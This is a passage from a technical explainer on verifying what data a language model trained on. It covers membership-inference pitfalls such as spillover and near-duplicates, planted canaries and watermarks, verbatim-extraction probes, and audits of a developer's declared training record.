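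A re-run could also correct for the effect of publication. If the developer removes only the book from the reference model's data and keeps the reviews, quotations and fan pages, both models learn about Harry Potter from the same pages. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of those pages' influence. An old checkpoint would work less well because it may predate many of them.

This assumes that the declared data is complete. Suppose the developer trained on news coverage of the firm's reports but left it off the declared list. The reference model would not have trained on the coverage, so the reports would score higher on the tested model even if the developer never had them. The difference would be real evidence of undeclared data, but the verifier would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the reports. If the verifier could be sure that the declaration was complete,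 it could search the data for the reports instead of running a statistical test. The test is therefore most needed when the declaration may be incomplete, which is also when the verifier has the least reason to trust the reference model.

### Spillover from similar documents

Undeclared text doesn't need to mention a document to raise its score. Training on one arXiv paper makes other arXiv papers slightly easier to predict, because they share vocabulary, notation and structure. This effect is called spillover. Banaei and colleagues measured it in their coin-flip experiment by comparing the scores of documents that they never inserted with the scores from the official run:

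| Documents never inserted | Average gain, nats per token |
|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.0421 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 |
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.0066 |

An inserted arXiv paper's score rose by about 0.065 in total. On average, 0.0232 of that came from inserting the paper itself, which is the effect the test is meant to detect. The rest, almost twice as much, was spillover that would have happened even if that paper had not been inserted.

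ArXiv papers supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, but the amount of similar text inserted doesn't explain the whole pattern. Edited versions of Wikipedia pages made up more of the inserted text than ordinary Wikipedia pages did, yet the uninserted edited versions gained less than the uninserted ordinary pages.

A verifier who ignores spillover will expect an unseen document to have the same score on both models, apart from random noise. Standardized ratios would then roughly follow a standard bell curve, in which only 1% of values exceed 2.33. When Banaei and colleagues applied that cutoff to their non-members, it flagged 48% of them, so they set their thresholds using the scores of real non-members.

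As with other mismatches, testing more documents does not help, because spillover shifts them all in the same direction. If b is the bias that remains after matching, σ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, and the developer used none of the documents, the average test statistic is:

z = b√n / σ

Suppose the matching is good and b is only 0.0022, a tenth of the effect of training on a document once. With the OLMo 2 standard deviation of 0.0309, a test with a stated FPR of 5% would have these true rates:

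| Matched pairs | True FPR |
|---|---|
| 13 | 8% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 73% |

The bias is much larger when the two groups are different kinds of document. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts. They had inserted neither, but the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials.

The best protection is to compare documents of the same kind, on the same subjects and from the same period, so that spillover affects both groups about equally. The documents must also be in the same format. In a side experiment, Banaei and colleagues scored one group of papers as LaTeX-derived text and the other as text extracted from PDFs. The official model's scores separated the groups with an AUC of 0.84, even though it had trained on neither. When every paper was in the same format, the AUC was 0.47 or 0.48. The market research firm should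 therefore convert its published and unreleased reports with the same software.

### Near-duplicates

Spillover is strongest when the developer trained on an almost identical text. News agencies sell the same article to many newspapers, which change the headline, cut a paragraph or add a local quotation. A developer may have trained on one newspaper's version but not another's.

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (September 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues tested whether membership inference can distinguish these cases. They used four kinds of training set: those with only the exact article, only a near-copy, both, or neither. Most evaluations compare only the first and last. From CC-News, a large set of news stories, they collected 200 articles that had naturally occurring near-copies and 100 that had none. Of all the distinct five-token sequences in an article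 and its near-copy, at least half appeared in both. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia 2.8B, randomly including or excluding each article.

LiRA's threshold was set to give a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) when neither the article nor a near-copy was in the training data. When the data contained a near-copy but not the article, LiRA wrongly identified the article as a member 99.7% of the time. The FPR stayed between 1% and 2% for articles with no near-copies, so the threshold was sound. In a repeat with GPT-2 and Wikipedia articles, near-copies raised the FPR from 1.4% to 81%.

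Removing duplicates before training did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues deleted texts with a similarity of 0.80 or more, a common type of cleaning, and trained again. At a stated FPR of 5%, the test still flagged 92% of articles that were not in the training data when their near-copies had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.70, and 99% when the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.80. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the articles caused far fewer errors, with an FPR of 10%.

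These models were fine-tuned on small datasets, where training leaves a strong trace. In a large pretraining run, a single near-copy would leave a much weaker trace and probably wouldn't push 99.7% of absent articles over the threshold. But the exact article would also leave a weaker trace, so it might be no easier to tell it from a near-copy.

The overall FPR depends on how common near-copies are. If π is the share of absent documents that have a near-copy in the training data, then:

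FPR = (1 − π) × FPR without near-copies + π × FPR with near-copies

If one in ten absent articles has a near-copy in the training data, the CC-News rates of 1% and 99.7% give an FPR of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%.

A verifier could raise the threshold until near-copies rarely cross it, but then the test detects very little. Liu and colleagues tried this with the simpler loss score, raising the threshold until the FPR with near-copies fell from 88% to 5%. The share of members that the test caught fell from 99% to 17% when the data contained near-copies, and from 34% to zero when it didn't. Training the reference models on the near-copies works better, but the verifier has to find them. For articles with eight near-copies each, the FPR was 70% with one in the reference data, 19% with two, and 6% with four, close to the intended 5%.

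An enclave that holds the declared data can search it for near-copies, which an outsider can't do, but it can't find near-copies that the developer didn't declare. Liu and colleagues recommend that a verifier who can't rule out near-copies give no verdict on the exact document and report only that the model trained on some version of it. They found this weaker claim easy to support on CC-News, with an AUC of 0.98.

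Whether the weaker claim is enough depends on the dispute. A benchmark's owner may not care which copy of a question the developer used, but a newspaper suing over its own edition probably does, especially if the developer had paid another newspaper for the same agency story.

### False positives in dataset inference

Mismatched documents also cause false positives in dataset inference. In a June 2026 study, Zarzecki and colleagues tested three methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Two were dataset inference methods, one by Maini and colleagues and the other by Zhao and colleagues. The third, CoDeC, shows the model another example from the same dataset and checks whether its predictions get worse, which may be a sign of memorization. The researchers could check 335 verdicts against known training data, and 201 of those (60%) were correct.

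Benchmarks usually have a training split that developers may use and a test split for measuring performance. Zarzecki and colleagues applied the method of Maini and colleagues to OLMo 2 assistants with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using test splits as the non-members. The method correctly detected that all three models had trained on the training split of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. But it also gave positive results on all three models for the training splits of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and DROP, a reading test. According to the study, none of the models had trained on either.

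Across the three benchmarks, the method wrongly flagged 6 of the 15 splits that the models had not trained on, a false-positive rate of 40%, although the threshold was a p-value of 0.1. The sample is small, and the errors are not independent because they come from only two benchmarks. The labels for the splits come from OLMo 2's published training recipe, so some of the positives would be correct if its web data contained unnoticed copies. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two halves of a benchmark differ in difficulty, style or how people wrote them, which would explain why the method made the same mistake at every model size.

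The method made a similar error on PLLuM, a family of Polish models. It indicated that all five base models had trained on a dataset that the developers used only later, to align the models with human preferences.

These errors make it hard to interpret results for commercial models. When Zarzecki and colleagues tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, the method often indicated that the models had trained on benchmarks. But it had also given that result on MMLU and DROP for models that supposedly never saw the questions.

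Before accusing anyone, a verifier can check for such a mismatch by running the whole test on a model that certainly didn't train on the suspect documents, such as one finished before they existed. If the test is also positive on that model, the two sets differ for some reason other than training. A negative result is less conclusive, because the second model may not be sensitive to the same differences.

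### How base rates affect an accusation

Even with an accurate FPR, most accusations can be wrong if members are rare. The share of flagged documents that really are members is called the precision. It depends on π, now the share of members among all the documents tested:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If a verifier screened 100,000 documents with the plain reference ratio, at its OLMo 2 TPR of 3.8% and an FPR of 1%, the results would be:

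| Share that are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

A publisher that screened its whole archive because a developer might have used a few articles could have a π as low as the one in the first row. A verifier with other evidence, such as server logs of the developer's crawler downloading the reports, would start with a much higher π.

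A stricter threshold may not improve precision. Each flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR / FPR, which is 3.8 in this example. At a 0.1% FPR, the plain ratio's TPR falls to 0.19%, so a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.9 and precision falls. The standardized ratio has a TPR of 2.94% at that FPR, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 29. But if only 0.2% of the documents are members, its precision is still only about 6%.

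Repeated documents are easier to detect, but most of the documents a test flags can still be false positives when few candidates are members. For arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted eight times, precision at a 1% false-positive rate was 81% when 5% of candidates were members, but only 13% when 0.2% were.

The same calculation applies to whole collections. Suppose data owners bring 1,000 disputes, and the developer used the collection in 50 of them. A test with 80% power and a 5% FPR would correctly flag 40 of those developers and wrongly flag about 48 others. With an FPR of 0.1% and enough extra documents to keep the power at 80%, it would wrongly flag only about one.

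That improvement depends on a true FPR of 0.1%. If mismatched documents raised it to 10%, the test would wrongly flag 95 developers, and about 70% of the developers it flagged would be innocent. In the CC-News experiment, a positive result multiplied the odds of membership by about 62 when the training data contained no near-copies of the article. When it did contain near-copies, a positive result left the odds unchanged, so it gave the verifier no information about whether the developer had used the exact article.

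## Planted random strings and verbatim reproduction

Ordinary membership tests have no guaranteed false-positive rate, because nobody knows exactly how the model would have scored a document without training on it. A data owner can avoid this problem by adding a random string, called a canary, to the document before publishing it. If the model never trained on the canary, the canary is no more likely to score highly than any other string the owner might have drawn.

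### The rank test

The owner draws a string x from a set X, with every string equally likely, and publishes it in the document. After the developer has trained the model, the verifier scores every string in X and ranks them from most to least probable. The test gives a positive result if x is in the top k. Zhang and colleagues prove that its false-positive rate has a simple limit, where |X| is the number of strings in X:

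FPR ≤ k / |X|

Suppose the developer did not train on x. The model would then have been the same whichever string the owner drew, so its ranking of X does not depend on the draw. At most k strings can be in the top k of that ranking, and the owner was equally likely to draw any of the |X| strings, so the chance that x is in the top k is at most k / |X|. This bound holds for every model the developer might have produced, so it also holds on average.

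The argument needs no reference model or held-out documents. It also deals with the "bad model" described earlier, which scores one particular text strangely. A model may well score some string unusually well by accident, but the owner, drawing at random, probably didn't pick that string.

Suppose a news publisher puts a random nine-digit number, such as 456-844-200, in each article. For a 1% FPR, the article's number has to rank among the 10 million most probable of the billion possible numbers. If it has to rank first (k = 1), the FPR is one in a billion. Scoring all billion at about five tokens each would take roughly 7,000 chip-hours on the trillion-parameter model used in the earlier cost estimate. The verifier can instead draw 999 alternatives at random. If the true number is more probable than all of them, the p-value is 0.001.

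The guarantee depends on how the owner makes the draw. A person who picks a "random" number may choose a date or a neat pattern, which a model could favour without having seen it. The rest of the training data must not depend on the draw either, so Zhang and colleagues suggest putting meaningless text in a part of the web page that browsers don't display, where people are unlikely to quote it. If another website copies the whole page, a positive result shows only that the developer trained on the original or a copy. The owner should also record the string and the set X before training starts. Otherwise, the owner could search for a string that the finished model favours and pretend to have drawn it.

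### How often a string has to appear

The limit on false positives does not determine the test's power. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, measured how well small models remember a random string that an owner appends to many documents. The evidence got stronger with more documents up to about 200, then improved little. It kept getting stronger with longer strings, because the average loss varies less between long random strings.

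They also tried an invisible marker that replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. The better of two versions was about as strong as a random string of length 20. But when several owners marked their own documents this way, the markers weakened one another, which hardly happened with random strings.

Wei and colleagues tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes that were already in its training data. Hashes look like random strings, and programmers often post them online. BLOOM reliably assigned higher probability to real hashes than to newly generated ones if the real hashes had occurred at least 90 times. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, while two others gave weak results because their many occurrences were concentrated in one document. However, BLOOM is a favourable case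 because it trained on about two tokens per parameter, which left it far more capacity for rare strings than most recent models have.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried a much harder case. They planted text in books that went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 2,300 training tokens per parameter. Another language model wrote the planted sequences, called traps, and each trap went into one book at random points. The training run passed over the books twice. For comparison, the researchers generated similar traps that they never planted. Using Llama 2 7B as the reference model, they obtained these AUCs:

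| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest and most repeated traps worked well. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap total 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the experiment, so a novelist could not hide them in a printed text. An online publisher could hide them across its articles, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler picks up hidden text on a page.

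Several trapped books would give better evidence than one. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.748 implies that about seven would give 80% power at a 5% FPR, since the verifier can generate unlimited unplanted traps for comparison. Less predictable traps also worked better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for the least predictable and 0.65 for the most. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits lowered the AUC from 0.748 to 0.697, so an enclave that has to compress the model would lose some of the evidence.

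### Cleaning and less obvious markers

Repeating a trap makes it easier to detect but also easier to remove. Developers commonly delete duplicate documents, which leaves traps in place because the surrounding text differs. Some also delete repeated passages, which would remove the traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, to avoid this deletion. A motivated developer who knew what to look for could still remove them.

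*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes a marker made of invented facts in ordinary prose, which filters are less likely to catch. The verifier can check for it by asking the finished assistant factual questions, without seeing token probabilities. But people can read and repeat an invented fact. If it spreads to other websites, the model may learn it there, and the limit of k / |X| no longer applies to the owner's own documents.

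An owner can also spread the randomness through the whole text. In *Leave No Trace*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite every example in a dataset while a secret key influenced its choice among plausible next words. A model that trains on the rewritten text picks up a slight preference for the same choices. The verifier uses the key to score words that the suspect model generates. The scores should average one half if the model didn't train on the dataset. The test keeps only positions where several words were plausible, because the key has little influence elsewhere.

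They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, using LoRA. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸ in 10 of the 12 cases, and 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. The calculation treats the scores of different words as independent, so the most extreme p-values are probably too small. Still, the best single-document test described earlier failed on models trained with LoRA, and pooling evidence from a whole watermarked dataset largely overcame that problem. The conditions made detection easier, since every example carried the watermark and the models trained on the data three times. A few watermarked reports in a large pretraining run would produce a much weaker signal.

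### Using randomness that is already there

A planted marker works only if the owner adds it before the developer collects the data. The market research firm in the earlier example can't mark reports that a developer may already have copied. But some published data already contains some randomness.

One example is the order of questions in a benchmark. Wei and colleagues describe a test, published by Oren and colleagues in 2023, that applies when the owner shuffled the questions before releasing them. A model that never trained on the file should have no tendency to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. The verifier compares the probability of the published order with that of other random orders. The proof above applies, with X as the set of possible orders, which has 3,628,800 members for just ten questions. The test relies on the developer having trained on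 the questions in the published order, so it would probably miss a benchmark that the developer shuffled again or gathered piecemeal from forums. The test is invalid if the owner sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, because a model may assign a higher probability to a sensible order it has never seen.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random-looking strings that occur naturally in documents, including hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. Anyone who knows the format can generate more strings of the same kind. This solves the usual problem of finding comparison data that resembles the suspect data but was not used in training. The method also works on already-trained models.

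For each real identifier, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 alternatives. They used a classifier to combine several membership scores, then ranked the real identifier among its alternatives. If the model didn't train on the data, the ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128, so a final test checks whether they are. They used 100 identifiers from each dataset and tested three Pythia models and OLMo 7B. The p-value was below 0.01 in all 31 cases where the model had trained on the dataset. In the seven cases where it hadn't, the p-values ranged from 0.066 to 0.96.

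These results are promising, but seven negative cases are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. The Stack Exchange result is also puzzling. No individual score exceeded an AUC of 0.51 for the largest Pythia model, yet the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001. The classifier may have found a pattern that no single score captures. More tests on data that the models never saw would help rule out a flaw in the procedure.

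The generated strings also have to match the real ones exactly. Rossi and colleagues found that even a mismatch in capitalisation causes false positives. They extended the method to the maths questions in GSM8K by changing the numbers in each question and recalculating the answer. The test gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for a Pythia model that they had fine-tuned on 100 questions. The guarantee is weaker here because question writers don't choose numbers at random. They may prefer round numbers, and a model may also assign those numbers a higher probability.

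If the reports the firm has already published contain enough shortened links, it could try this method on them. It would first need to check whether the same links appeared in its newsletters or press releases.

### Measuring verbatim reproduction

In a memorization probe, the verifier looks for much stronger evidence than a slight preference. The verifier gives the model a passage from the text (the prefix) and tests whether it continues with the exact words that come next (the suffix, usually 50 tokens long). A verifier with only a chat interface has to request many continuations and look for a match. A verifier with the weights can compute the exact probability of the suffix by running the text through the model once.

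If the model gives each of the suffix's 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it would produce the exact suffix roughly once in 200 attempts. The product shrinks so quickly that even a 0.1% probability for the whole suffix means the model gave nearly every token a high probability.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They started a new 100-token window every ten characters and used its first half as the prefix. A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. They measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix.

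The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The table gives the coverage of two of them, with stricter thresholds, for three models whose developers trained on Books3:

| Book | Model | Suffix probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
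| | Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| | Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Pythia 12B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was 96.3% at the 0.1% threshold. The researchers then gave it only the book's opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it keep writing from its own output. It generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers inserted the chapter headings because the model tended to stop there.

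Even for Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, so a probe with short prefixes would miss most of the books in the model's training data. Longer prefixes can greatly increase coverage. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prefix was lengthened from 50 tokens to 800.

An exact-match test can also be too strict. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five token changes. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also allows small differences when checking long outputs from commercial models, but requires the matching text to be long so that short coincidences don't count as extraction.

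### Setting the threshold with unseen text

The 0.1% threshold was a cautious guess. In four books published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff, the only suffixes that reached it were copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of those books, which had about 62,000 suffixes, no other suffix had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵. A much lower threshold might therefore detect more memorization without adding false positives.

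In 2026, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold by pairing each of four older books with one by the same author that was too new for the model to have trained on. They removed passages that the newer book quoted from older works, such as the repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the comparison book for *The Hunger Games*. They then used the highest suffix probability in the rest of the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

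The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorized more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%) and just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%). For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the share was 31.3%. Only one suffix from the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, passed.

An outsider could never find most of this evidence by sampling. For a 95% chance of producing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an outsider would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. With 100,000 attempts per suffix, an outsider could expect to recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. A verifier with the weights in an enclave can calculate the same probabilities in one pass, so this access makes memorization probes much more effective.

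Very low thresholds are also easier to cross for reasons other than memorization. Each threshold is the highest score from a single comparison book and doesn't guarantee a false positive rate. The older books may also score higher because they have had years of reviews, summaries and quotations. Two of the pairs are books from the same series that share characters, which reduces this problem. The results hold up fairly well when the thresholds are raised 100,000-fold, with coverage of the three memorized books still at 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

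Suffix length matters as much as the threshold. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from pages dated after its cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages when it always chose the most probable next token. The false-positive rate was 1.84%, so ordinary prediction could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and one of the 5,000 others, a passage that turned out to have been in the training data too.

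Exact probabilities made the test more powerful. With the threshold set for a 0.1% FPR, it detected about 2.7% of the training passages with 50-token suffixes and 1.2% with 10-token ones. The first figure is close to the 2.94% that the standardized ratio achieved in the OLMo 2 experiment, though the probe did not need a near-perfect reference model. The comparison is loose because the models and texts differed. The Wikipedia test also separated members from non-members by date, which can inflate detection rates.

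### Reproducing a text that was not in the data

Even an exact reproduction of a text may not show that the developer trained on that exact text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting texts from the training data and training the models again. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Then they gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the documents for which it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents.

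Next, they deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed up to about 40% of them. When they instead deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the retrained model completed about 1%.

The researchers examined a random sample of the surviving texts and found near-copies of every one in the original training data, which the exact filter had missed because of small differences. The texts that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had produced a distinctive passage without a similar text to learn from.

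They also showed how a developer could exploit a definition of membership based on exact overlaps. They took short texts too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article and a Google blog post. For each text, they created up to 2,000 altered copies and fine-tuned models on those alone. Replacing about half the tokens with random ones left no long overlap with the original, yet even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the texts exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked, but cutting the text into short chunks mostly failed.

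A developer that trained on such copies could truthfully deny that the data contained the article's exact wording, but a verifier who saw the model reproduce the article would still be right to conclude that the data contained most of its content in some form. Cooper and colleagues (2026) object that studies like this one count near-copies as non-members. They argue that extraction is good evidence of memorization once a comparison with unseen text has set the threshold. The dispute is largely about what counts as a member. Both experiments suggest that a model that reproduces a long and distinctive passage has trained on that passage or something very close to it.

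### Choosing passages and prompts

Zhang and colleagues give a rough formula for the risk that a model produces a passage by chance:

FPR ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

The sequence "1 2 3 4" has essentially only one plausible continuation, so a correct completion is useless as evidence. The opening of a news report could continue in a vast number of ways. The formula assumes that they are all about equally likely, which is never quite true, so it can help in choosing passages but can't be used to calculate an error rate.

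Trying many prompts weakens the evidence, and a carefully designed prompt can effectively supply the answer. Cooper and colleagues tested a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it worked for both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take," and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The signed plan for an enclave test should therefore fix the prompts in advance. The simplest choice is the text just before each passage.

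Passages also need to be rare. Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran the probe for *We Were Eight Years in Power* on Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The model reproduced text in four places, all widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A publisher that tested only those passages would have wrongly accused Microsoft of using the book.

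The market research firm should pick passages of its own analysis with at least 50 tokens to predict, and leave out disclaimers, tables and anything that journalists have quoted. It should search the web for other copies and run the same probe on its unreleased reports to set the threshold. A passage that clears the threshold by many orders of magnitude would be better evidence than a slight average shift across a thousand reports. The probe may well find nothing, though, because a model is unlikely to memorize a paywalled report that appeared only once in its training data.

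## Checking a declared training record against the model

The tests above start from documents that the verifier supplies. A developer can offer more evidence by providing a declared training record: the data in the order the model trained on it, the code, the random seeds and a series of checkpoints. If the record is true, each document should have a detectable effect on the model at a known point in training, which the verifier can check for. The record can stay as private as the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer give the verifier only hashes of the data and checkpoints, and supply the full versions only on a secure cluster. An enclave could serve the same purpose.

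### Memorization from one checkpoint to the next

Choi and colleagues divide the training run into segments, with a checkpoint after each. They compare a document's loss with the average loss on a validation set, which consists of similar documents that the developer held out. The memorization score of document d at checkpoint W is:

M(d, W) = mean validation loss − loss on d

The jump in this score over segment i is:

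ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a segment lowers the validation loss from 3.20 to 3.18 nats per token and one document's loss from 3.30 to 3.20. The document's score, which is the validation loss minus the document's loss, rises by 0.08, from −0.10 to −0.02. Scoring the document relative to the validation loss removes the effect of the model's general improvement. Most tests of a single document are weak because documents differ in difficulty, and comparing the document's scores before and after the segment removes that effect too.

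The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18 segments. On average, documents had their highest memorization score at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained them. Published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. It was clearer in larger models and fainter near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, the jumps in score for trained and unseen documents overlapped almost completely, but the effect was still clear in the largest. The experiments did not test models with more than 1 billion parameters.

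The score declines after its peak, as in the OLMo 2 study, but part of it lasts for several segments. If a developer spliced together records from two different runs, the checkpoints after the join would lack traces of the segments before it. In a GPT-2 test of such a record, the break was easy to see.

### A limit on how much the developer left out

A developer might list documents that it never used, for example to exaggerate how much safety data a model received. To estimate how many of a segment's listed documents were unused, the verifier can choose a cutoff for ΔM that a known share of validation documents fall below, such as 10%. Documents that the model trained on should rarely fall below the cutoff. Unused documents should fall below it about as often as validation documents, because the model trained on neither.

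Let κ be the share of the segment that the developer omitted, v the share of validation documents below the cutoff, and a the share of trained documents below it. Then:

share of the segment below the cutoff = (1 − κ) × a + κ × v ≥ κ × v

κ ≤ (share of the segment below the cutoff) / v

If 10% of validation documents and 3% of claimed documents fall below a cutoff, the developer omitted at most about 30% (3 / 10) of the claimed documents from training. The true share is probably lower, because some trained documents also fall below the cutoff. If 1% of them do, the first equation gives κ as about 22%. If 3% do, the developer may have omitted nothing.

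The 3% is an estimate. With a sample of 1,000 documents, its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 4%, so the limit could be between 20% and 40%. The derivation also assumes that the developer chose the omitted documents at random. If the developer dropped one kind of text and kept similar texts, spillover might raise the scores of the missing documents and make the limit too low. A few hundred missing safety examples would also barely change the result for a whole segment, so a verifier who cares about safety examples should test them separately, against held-out safety examples.

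Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 training segments from which they had omitted 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. Using 1% of the documents, it consistently distinguished complete segments from incomplete ones, even when only 5% of the data was missing. A high limit on how much data could be missing doesn't prove that any is, so they use the limit to decide which segments to re-run.

The checks take about 1.3% of the compute used for training. For each segment, the verifier samples 1% of the documents and computes their losses at two checkpoints, then computes the same number of losses for comparison documents. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, that is about 80,000 times the compute needed to score 2,000 documents on the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.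 Re-running segments takes additional compute.

### Tying the data to one random order

A developer might also work backwards from the finished weights to construct a false record that leads to them. Baker and colleagues therefore require that re-running the declared training gives the declared results, and that it is infeasible to produce a record that passes this check without doing the training.

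To meet the second requirement, Choi and colleagues don't let the developer choose the order of the training data. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to produce the random seed for both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document would produce an unrelated order. If the checkpoints fit the order, the developer must have settled on that dataset before training.

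To check the fit, the verifier samples documents that the record assigns to a segment and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for the whole training set. If the declared order is false, each document has a 50% chance of being above the median, so a count of 65 out of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.002. The verifier can also pool the counts from all the segments.

Checks that rely on hashing the training data in advance do not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data as it trains. Developers use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training assistants. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated such data, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

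### Traces of the order in the finished model

A finished model retains some trace of its training order, even without the checkpoints. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this trace to show that one model derives from another in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment that has been erased and written over, often with the old text still faintly visible. Later training likewise weakens the traces of earlier text without fully removing them, so the model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to text it saw more recently. The test calculates the rank correlation ρ between the log-probabilities of training sequences and their positions in the training order.

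The p-value comes from comparing the real order with random ones, as in the test of a benchmark's question order. If the developer shuffled its data and the tested model has no connection to that training run, the real order is another random shuffle, so the p-value is exact whatever the data contains. In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a standard formula for the distribution of ρ instead of generating random orders.

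The correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. For 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate, it needs roughly 6.19 / ρ² sequences:

| Correlation | Sequences of 64 tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 620 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 62,000 | 4 million |
| 0.001 | 6.2 million | 400 million |

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models derived from Pythia with 100,000 tokens and models derived from OLMo with 5 million. Both amounts are smaller than the 2,000 documents in the earlier estimate. The tests subtracted a reference model's log-probabilities, which reduced the text needed about tenfold. The best reference was a model trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

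Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The trace also survived long further pretraining. After one OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, the test needed 64 million tokens to detect the order of the model's first pass through the data, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. After a second OLMo model had trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens to reach a p-value below 10⁻⁴. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that models' internal activations also encode how recently they trained on something, which a verifier with the weights might be able to use.

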